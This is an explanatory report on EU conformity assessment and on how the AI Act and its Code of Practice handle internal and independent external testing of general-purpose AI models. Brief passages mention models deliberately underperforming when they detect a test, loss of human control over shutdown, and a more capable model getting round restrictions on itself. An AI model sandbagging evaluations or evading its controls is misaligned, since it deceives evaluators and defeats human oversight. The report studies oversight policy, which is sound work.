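# Mandatory outside testing or self-assessment: how the EU checks general-purpose AI models before and after release

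## How EU product-safety law decides who tests a product

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The European Union regulates them under its 2024 AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises their developers. People disagree about whether the developer alone should test the most capable models, with the regulator checking its work, or whether an independent outsider should test them too.

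Under self-assessment, a company about to release a new model in Europe has its own staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They write up the results, the company releases the model, and officials can investigate afterwards. Under mandatory outside testing, the company must also let an independent organisation test the model before release, even if its own staff found nothing to worry about, and again once the model is in use. The rules now in force fall between these two approaches.

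EU legislators have faced the same choice with physical products for decades, and their answer varies by product. A toymaker can usually assess its own toys, but a pacemaker manufacturer needs an outside body to assess its device.

### From legal requirement to CE mark

The New Legislative Framework is the common set of rules on which the EU builds its product-safety laws. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, traces it to two acts adopted on the same day in 2008. One is a regulation on accreditation, the official vetting of testing bodies. The other is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template whose clauses legislators copy into the law on toys, lifts or pressure equipment, filling in the blanks. They may depart from it where a sector has special needs, but they should justify doing so.

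Each product law starts from essential requirements, which set the result a manufacturer must achieve and leave the method open. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report, gives the example of a law that requires a toy to be safe without listing every test the manufacturer should run.

Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission asks one of three European standards organisations, all private bodies, for a standard that turns the legal requirement into measurements and test methods. Once the EU's Official Journal carries a reference to that standard, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show without this presumption that the product meets the law. Of about 27,000 European standards, some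 3,650 are harmonised, according to Gândul. Writing one takes six years on average. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes a Commission plan to cut that to four.

Before selling the product, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the requirements. At the least, the manufacturer must compile a technical file containing the design drawings, a risk analysis, a list of the standards applied and the test reports. It must keep this file available to the authorities for ten years.

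The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. By adding the mark, the manufacturer declares that the product meets every applicable EU requirement and takes full responsibility for that. For many products, no outsider has checked anything by this point.

Once products are on the market, national authorities check them, a process called market surveillance. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk evaluates the product. If it finds a breach, it must tell the company to fix the product, withdraw it or recall it. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the product from its national market, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which may object. Authorities can also act against a product that meets every legal requirement and still endangers people, so a correct declaration does not protect a company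 from a recall.

### The menu of modules

The Decision's assessment procedures, called modules, determine how much an outsider checks before sale. They range from no outside involvement to an outside examination of every item. The outsider is usually a notified body, an independent and in most cases private organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out third-party assessments.

| Module | What the manufacturer does | What an outside body does |
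|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Tests the product, compiles the file, declares conformity | Nothing |
| A1 and A2: internal control with supervised checks | The same as under A | Tests specific aspects of every product (A1) or checks samples at random intervals (A2); the manufacturer may use an accredited in-house body instead |
| B: type examination | Submits the design and, as a rule, a specimen | Examines the design, tests any specimen, issues or refuses a certificate |
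| C to F: production stage, following B | Declares that its products match the approved type | Ranges from nothing (basic C) through approving and monitoring a quality system (D, E) to verifying the products (F) |
| G: unit verification | Submits the individual product | Examines, tests and certifies that product |
| H: full quality assurance | Runs a quality system for design, manufacture and testing | Approves the system, audits it and may visit unannounced |
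| H1: full quality assurance with design examination | The same as under H, and submits the design | Also examines the design and certifies it |

Under Module B, the notified body examines the product, while under Module H it examines whether the manufacturer has sound procedures for design and testing and whether staff follow them. Module H auditors may test products during an unannounced visit, but they do not have to. Module B also requires the manufacturer to report any modification that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it, which is a much heavier burden for a product updated every few weeks than for a boiler.

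An accredited in-house body falls between self-assessment and outside testing. It belongs to the manufacturer, but it must be a separate part of the company, have no role in designing or making the products, and satisfy a national accreditation body that it is impartial.

Legislators decide which of these modules apply to a product, although a law often lets the manufacturer choose among several. Under the 2008 Decision, legislators should pick modules that suit the type of product and the kind and degree of risk, and avoid procedures too burdensome for those risks. Where they require a third party, they should consider the manufacturer's need to choose between an audit of its quality system and certification of the product.

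In the preamble to the Decision, the legislators explained why they prefer that manufacturers assess their own products. They reasoned that a company knows in detail how it designs and makes its product, so it is best placed to do the whole assessment, and they concluded that the obligation should remain the manufacturer's alone. Notified bodies are consistent with this principle, because even under the strictest modules the manufacturer signs the declaration and answers for the product. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency does the assessment itself before it lets anyone sell the drug. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius drew this contrast in 2021, and the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst repeat it in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*.

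The Decision has strict rules on the independence of notified bodies. A notified body may not design, make, supply or maintain the products it assesses, or do consultancy work that conflicts with its judgement. Its assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments they complete or their results. After a member state proposes a new body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no accreditation certificate. A manufacturer may apply to only one notified body at a time for a type examination, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The manufacturer still chooses the body, and the body may release its type-examination report only with the manufacturer's agreement, though the Commission and member states can ask for the results.

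The Commission has begun to revise the framework, including its modules. In a reply on file with the European Parliament (2026), it said it expected to adopt a legislative proposal in the third quarter of 2026. A Czech newspaper report on the planned package, *Konec jedovatých hraček* (Hospodářské noviny), describes tighter market surveillance that would mostly affect importers from outside the EU.

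### Four products, four routes

A manufacturer of wooden train sets can normally assess their safety itself. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 allows this self-assessment, called module A, if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If no such standards exist, or the manufacturer has not followed them in full, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine the toy, even if it is no more dangerous than others.

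Who tests a pressure vessel depends on how hazardous it is. The Pressure Equipment Directive of 2014 sorts vessels into four categories by their pressure, their volume and how dangerous their contents are. Manufacturers assess category I vessels themselves. From category II upwards, a notified body takes part, and in category IV it has to examine either the design or the individual vessel.

Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, the risk to the patient determines whether a device needs outside assessment. The maker of an ordinary wheelchair declares conformity on its own. A pacemaker belongs to the highest risk class, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body before selling it.

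Machinery is the product category closest to AI. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. From January 2027, however, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) requires them to use a notified body for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and for machines that contain such self-learning systems to perform a safety function. An example would be a system that learns to detect people near a robot arm and stops the arm in time. The manufacturer needs a notified body even if it has followed harmonised standards, because legislators judged that following a standard was not enough when the behaviour someone's safety depends on can change.

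### How the AI Act applies the model to high-risk systems

The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 and based its core on the New Legislative Framework. That core covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and mainly those the Act classes as high-risk. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, already covered by laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. The rest fall within eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

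A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must put the system through a conformity assessment, which covers its quality management, the technical documentation and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself, by internal control, in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. The eighth area covers biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Their provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission issues as a substitute. Otherwise it must use a notified body, as under the rule for toys.

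While the Act was still a draft, Europe's data protection authorities asked unsuccessfully for more third-party assessment. Kaminski and Selbst report that scholars and activists have seriously criticized the Act for letting providers certify themselves where fundamental rights are at stake. They find it in some ways more surprising that the Act also allows this for critical infrastructure, where a failure can be physically dangerous. The division is hard to explain by risk alone, since a hiring system and a system that helps run a power grid get the same light procedure even though very different things can go wrong with them.

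For AI inside a product that another law already covers, the provider follows that law's procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments, clarified in July 2026 that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. If the product law lets the manufacturer avoid a third party by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

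The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the whole scheme. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028. The legislators said that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory and assessment structures. Self-assessment is difficult without finished standards, as is third-party assessment without authorised bodies. Machinery no longer follows the ordinary route. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus kept the requirement for a notified body to assess self-learning safety functions.

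Another change makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires before a system goes on sale, if the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which assess the system but not the underlying model, and the provider pays. The change affects few systems, chiefly biometric ones, because the new provision excludes these developers' AI in products under Annex I, and most systems under Annex III need only internal control.

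### Models without a CE mark

An AI model is the trained component that produces the output, and it becomes a system when a developer adds further parts, such as a user interface. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many systems and applications. The definition applies however the provider markets the model. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market, or releasing it, means making it available in the EU for the first time.

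A smaller group of these models carries what the Act calls systemic risk, which is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can cause large-scale harm across the EU market. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on factors such as its size and number of users, and can amend the threshold as the technology changes. About 20 models were above the threshold in May 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Kaminski and Selbst cite.

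Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out model evaluation, which covers any structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing, is model evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to draw out harmful behaviour. An external evaluator is a person or organisation that evaluates a model and is independent of its provider.

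Under the Act, an external evaluator is not a notified body. Kaminski and Selbst write that conformity assessment, the centrepiece of product-safety law, "just doesn't apply" to general-purpose models. Providers of these models do not sign a declaration of conformity or affix a CE mark. Member states do not authorise bodies to certify the models, and national market surveillance authorities do not supervise the providers. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request changes.

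Kaminski and Selbst attribute the departure mainly to timing. The Commission had finished its draft before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. When public concern about such models grew, legislators inserted new provisions instead of rewriting the text. These provisions borrowed some of the draft's concepts and relied on other institutions. Legislators also treated the models as inherently transnational, which favoured a single European supervisor over 27 national ones. The core of the Act also fits these models poorly, because it is designed for AI systems with a particular purpose, against which someone can check whether they are accurate and safe enough. A model that can write code, give medical information and plan a holiday has no such single purpose.

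The legislators therefore never chose a module for these models, and the framework's general principles do not settle which one should apply. The 2008 preamble favours assessment by the manufacturer, who knows the product best. But the modules provide for more outside scrutiny as risk rises, and the laws on toys and machinery add it where standards are missing or a safety function can learn. A small part of the product-safety model survived the late drafting. Under Article 40, a general-purpose model that follows harmonised standards is presumed to conform, although, as Kaminski and Selbst remark, the Act nowhere requires such a model to conform.

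## What the rules now require of general-purpose models before and after release

Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

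The article does not mention outside testers, but Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, refers to internal or independent external testing. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published on 10 July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models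 carry systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments in that chapter, with detailed measures under each and the rules on testing in appendices.

The chairs wrote the *Safety & Security Chapter* assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

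Since the Code is voluntary, "must" in what follows describes what a signatory has committed itself to do.

### Which risks a signatory has to examine

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It does not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

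The duty to bring in outsiders attaches to each identified risk, so it matters a great deal who does the identifying. Measure 2.1 of the Code has two parts. In one, the signatory draws up its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic and stem from its model. The other part leaves it no choice. A signatory must always treat four specified risks as identified:

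- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that the model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

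A signatory therefore cannot avoid an outside evaluation for cyber offence by concluding that its model is harmless in that respect. For risks other than the four above, it needs an outside evaluation only if it has itself identified the risk. The clearest example is threats to fundamental rights, which the Code does not include among the specified risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission lists these threats, along with the four above, as risks that the most advanced providers must address. But if a signatory looks for a risk to fundamental rights and finds none that is systemic, it does not need an outsider to test for it.

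### Testing by the provider and by outsiders

The signatory's own tests begin during development. At trigger points it sets in advance, such as a certain amount of training, it runs lighter checks, which can be fully automated. The tests for the full assessment before release must meet a much higher standard, set out in Appendix 3. They must be accurate, reproducible by other researchers, and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They can include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, and studies that compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour.

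A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. Testers must match the effort of a realistic attacker. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. If the signatory relies on safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous requests, testers must try to break them.

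Appendix 3.5 adds the outside evaluators. "In addition to internal model evaluations", a signatory must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model with regard to the systemic risk, to the same Appendix 3 standard. An evaluator qualifies if it:

- has significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- has appropriate information security;
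- has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs any.

An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not specify whether a fee for the work counts as financial dependence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence.

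Under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, the signatory must also give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Access can include the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), its raw scores for each possible next word, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). It can also include a version with the fewest safeguards, often called a helpful-only model, which answers dangerous requests that the public version refuses. Without that version, a tester may measure how well the refusals work but learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The information can include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts), relevant training data and earlier test results.

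The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length of time for most risks and methods, but this is not a fixed minimum. The time has to cover designing, debugging and running the tests, and analysing the results. Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The signatory may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their express permission. Otherwise, it could learn the tests and prepare for them next time.

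Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The objection is largely right. The appendix names forms that access might take, but it asks for them only "as appropriate" and leaves the signatory to judge first what is appropriate. A signatory that offers an outsider only the public version of its model could claim that this was enough for the risk in question, and the AI Office would have to show why it was not.

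External evaluators' findings do not bind the signatory either. The signatory must take them into account, but it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and may release the model if it concludes they are. An external evaluator that finds a serious problem cannot block the release, whereas a notified body can keep a pacemaker off the market by refusing to certify it.

The signatory must apply criteria it set beforehand, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which could let them accept more risk if a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office insisted that they use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

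### When a signatory can go without an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 has two exemptions. One is for a "similarly safe or safer model", a new model that the signatory judges to be no riskier than an earlier model, known in the Code as a "safe reference model". The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another.

Appendix 2.1 sets out which models can serve as the reference. There are three conditions:

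- The model either was on the market before the Code's publication, or has been through the full assessment, with a finding that its risks are acceptable and a report to the AI Office.
- The signatory knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced).
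- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference even though no outsider ever tested it under the Code. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. These models cannot serve as references for a new flagship model that clearly outperforms them on dangerous tasks, but they might for a smaller, cheaper one.

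Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must then pass a comparison with the reference:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a minor increase in ability if it does not materially increase the risk.
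- There are no known differences, such as a new design or weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown.

If the signatory is unsure about the benchmark scores or either model's characteristics, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. Still, its own staff run the benchmarks and judge what counts as minor. For the four specified risks, the signatory is therefore released from the duty if it finds that the model is no more dangerous than the last one, but not if it merely considers the model safe.

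The minor increases allowed under this exemption could also add up. An exempted model still goes through the rest of the assessment, and then it can apparently serve as the reference for the next model. Several small steps might therefore take a company well beyond the last model that an outsider tested. The appendix sets no explicit limit on such a chain, though a signatory that saw the risk growing from one model to the next would struggle to meet the last condition in the list.

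A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it was riskier than previously thought. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped, including the outside evaluation. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless its risks are no longer acceptable.

The other exemption applies if the signatory looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must have started the search early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of sufficient search effort. The signatory may then go ahead without an outside evaluator, but it must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code does not state how much weight that uncertainty should carry.

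The two exemptions have different effects after release:

| | Similarly safe or safer model | No qualified evaluator found |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Not required for that risk | Not required, but the signatory must allow for the added uncertainty |
| Free access for outside testers after release | Not required for that risk | Still required |
| Explanation owed to the AI Office | How the reference model and the new model meet the criteria | How the search met the conditions |

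### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and gives a detailed justification for going ahead. On outside evaluation in particular, it must contain:

- any available reports by the external evaluators;
- an account of the access and resources the evaluators received, unless they send this to the AI Office themselves;
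- the reasons for choosing those evaluators;
- whether and how their input influenced the decision to release the model;
- if no outsider took part, an explanation of which exemption applied and why.

The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. Those agreements also limit what the signatory has to pass on, so the AI Office may not get every evaluator's report in full. But it can check the signatory's conclusions against raw test material, because the signatory's own report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

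The signatory can release the model without waiting for a reply. It can also send most of the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim version must justify the release and explain what part outside evaluators played in the decision. The evaluators' own reports, or the explanation for not using any, can arrive up to three weeks after release.

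For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. It must also update the report whenever it has reason to believe its case for releasing the model no longer holds, perhaps because of a serious incident or a better method of testing. Either kind of update requires a new full assessment. The rule on outside evaluators applies to that assessment too, with the same exemptions, and nobody has to repeat work that is still valid. If the signatory itself changes the model enough to require an update, it must finish the assessment before making the new version available.

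### Opening the model to testers after release

Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to monitor a model once it is on the market, for example by collecting feedback from users, paying rewards to people who report flaws, or watching online forums for signs of misuse. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office explained how records of real use can complement the tests done before release. The Code has required monitoring after release from the start, so Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) overstates what was new when it describes this as a change from a snapshot to continuous observation.

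The same measure gives outsiders a role. The signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

The provider can give evaluators access to the model over the internet, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download it. The provider must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and it can set stricter ones for the less protected version of the model. It may look at the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission.

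Measure 3.5 also bars the signatory from suing the evaluators, cutting off their access or otherwise retaliating against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

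Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give testers access to the model, but not to commission any tests. Before release, by contrast, the signatory must ensure that an evaluation takes place or show that an exemption applies. If evaluators lack the time or money to use their access under Measure 3.5, or choose to study something else, the model may go untested by outsiders even though the signatory has complied.

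### An example: better at hacking, no better at biology

Suppose a fictional company called Halden has signed the Code. Its current model, Halden 1, has been fully assessed, and the AI Office has the Model Report for it, so Halden 1 can serve as a safe reference model. The company now wants to release Halden 2. In the company's own tests, Halden 2 breaks into far more practice computer systems than Halden 1 did, but it scores no higher on questions and tasks about biological weapons.

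Halden's staff start with biological risks. The Code groups these with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, so they check those scores as well and find no increase. They also look for differences the scores could miss, because the exemption might fail even with identical results if, for example, Halden 2 could operate laboratory equipment and Halden 1 could not. They find no such difference, so for this group of risks Halden 2 counts as a similarly safe or safer model and Halden needs no outside evaluator.

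Halden cannot use the exemption for cyber offence, because the increase is neither negligible nor minor. Its engineers believe that their filters will stop criminals from using the new skills. They may be right, but Halden still has to look for an outside evaluator. It also has to make separate comparisons for manipulation and loss of control. The comparison for loss of control needs some care, because a model that is better at breaking into computers may also be better at getting round the restrictions on itself.

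Halden publishes a call for cyber evaluators and leaves it open for four weeks. If a qualified team applies, Halden might spend a week on the contract and on background checks for anyone who could access the model's parameters. It then gives the team four weeks with the model, including the version without safeguards. The process takes about nine weeks from the call to the results, so Halden would be wise to begin while it is still training the model. If the team gets past the filters in several ways, Halden must take this into account. If it then no longer considers the risk acceptable, it must improve the filters and assess the model again before release.

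If no suitable evaluator applies, Halden can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must then treat its own results as less certain. It could respond by strengthening the filters or by offering the model only to vetted customers at first. It could also decide that its existing safety margin was wide enough. The AI Office would learn of that decision from the Model Report, at about the time of release.

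After release, Halden must offer outside testers free access to Halden 2 to test for cyber offence, even if it found an evaluator earlier. It does not have to offer access for biology. A university group applies and, three months later, finds a way to make the model attack a power company's network. Halden can normally delay publication of the finding by up to six weeks while it fixes the problem. If the finding undermines its case for releasing the model, Halden must also update the Model Report and carry out a new full assessment. That assessment must include an outside evaluation for cyber offence unless an exemption applies this time.

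Suppose somebody discovers a year later that Halden 1 gives real help with growing a dangerous virus. Halden 1 is then no longer a safe reference model. Within six months, Halden must either find another safe reference model for Halden 2 or arrange the outside biology evaluation it skipped.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, which many of these companies may not have, so being on the list does not mean that outsiders test a company's models.

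Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed the code of practice. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). The list of signatories also includes none of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice owes the same four duties under Article 55(1) if it releases a model with systemic risk in the EU. It must use what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means" to show that it fulfils them. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns that this may take more time and effort than following the Code. The law firm UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter controls for such companies, and writes that signatories should benefit from a presumption of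 compliance. But Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider meets its duties under the Act.

Meta has not committed to having outsiders test its models. The company could argue that thorough testing by its own staff satisfies Article 55(1), which does not mention outside testers. The AI Office seems unlikely to accept that readily, since in October 2026 the European Commission called the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risk and cited Article 55(1)(b) as the basis. In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, including some questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies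 that received those questions, so it is unclear whether any had declined to sign.

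## The case for outside testing of every leading model, whatever risk its developer has found

The first draft of the Code of Practice went further on outside testing than the final text. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. Industry representatives opposed the idea through every later draft.

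People who wanted more outside testing disagreed about whether the third draft, from March 2025, brought them closer to it. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, complained that the drafters had severely restricted external audits. Gaia Marcus, director of the British Ada Lovelace Institute, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment. Both may have been right, because Küsters was comparing the text with earlier versions in general and Marcus only with the second draft. Marcus also thought the safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft.

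The fullest statement of the case appeared that same month in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), by Lisa Soder of Interface, a European think tank, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The paper proposed that the Code require a third-party assessment by default, whatever the developer thought of the model's risks. A developer would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

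The final Code came close to this. Its example of a sufficient search also lasts four weeks. But it added the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, and it requires only that outsiders test the model. Soder and Oueslati also wanted them to review how the company manages risk.

Other supporters of outside testing have not asked for such a strict rule. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. Its response, *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, calls independent assessment "crucial" for the range of expertise it brings and for public trust in the results, but welcomes a requirement that covers "some" models. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, the Dutch organisation ALLAI counts the requirement among the Code's strengths, "although potential loopholes remain".

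### Who decides whether anyone checks

Marcus's remark about self-exclusion points to a problem of circularity. Suppose that a developer needs an outside test only if it has found a serious risk itself. The argument against such a rule runs as follows:

1. An outside test is useful mainly because it can catch a developer's mistakes, including risks that the developer never noticed.
2. Under the rule, the developer's own findings decide whether an outside test takes place.
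3. A developer that misses a risk has no finding to report, so nobody else looks for that risk.
4. The rule therefore fails in the cases where an outside test would be most useful.

An industry submission on the third draft came close to proposing such a rule. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only if three conditions were met: the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The developer would be the first judge of the risks and of its own expertise, and a company whose biologists had overlooked a danger would probably not recognize that it lacked the expertise to assess it.

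Developers left to decide which risks to assess have produced incomplete lists. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the companies' published safety frameworks with the new Code. None fully covered the four risks that the Code specifies. Anthropic's framework had no comprehensive process for cyber offence and did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. A framework is a policy document, so a gap in it does not prove that the company ran no tests for that risk, but it does mean that the company had not publicly committed to testing for it.

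The best reply is that the Code already limits its reliance on the developer's own judgment. Signatories must always examine the four specified risks, whatever they think of their model. When they identify other risks, they must take into account information from the AI Office and its panel of independent scientists, so officials can raise a risk that the company missed. Some of the testing must be open-ended. The safety margin must also allow for the possibility that tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

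This reply works well for a new flagship model and the four specified risks. It is much weaker for other risks, because a safety margin makes a company more careful only about risks it has measured. The Code requires signatories to consider examples such as major accidents, harm to public mental health and concentration of power, but a signatory can still decide that none of these belongs on its final list of risks. Even for the four specified risks, the exemption for similarly safe models is somewhat circular, because it rests on the developer's own benchmarks.

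More outside tests would not solve all of this, because an evaluator hired to test for cyber offence will report only on that risk. Somebody also has to check the developer's list of risks for omissions, so the review of risk management in Soder and Oueslati's proposal matters more than it may seem. Under the Code, the AI Office is responsible for this check, after it receives the Model Report.

### Testers who gain from a good result

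Like most manufacturers, an AI developer loses money if its tests delay a release. Soder and Oueslati argue that the conflict of interest is worse for AI because testers have so much freedom to choose the tasks, the number of attempts and when to stop. A company can therefore bias the results without falsifying anything. Soder and Oueslati compare this to writing and grading your own exam, and conclude that somebody without a stake in the release should do some of the testing.

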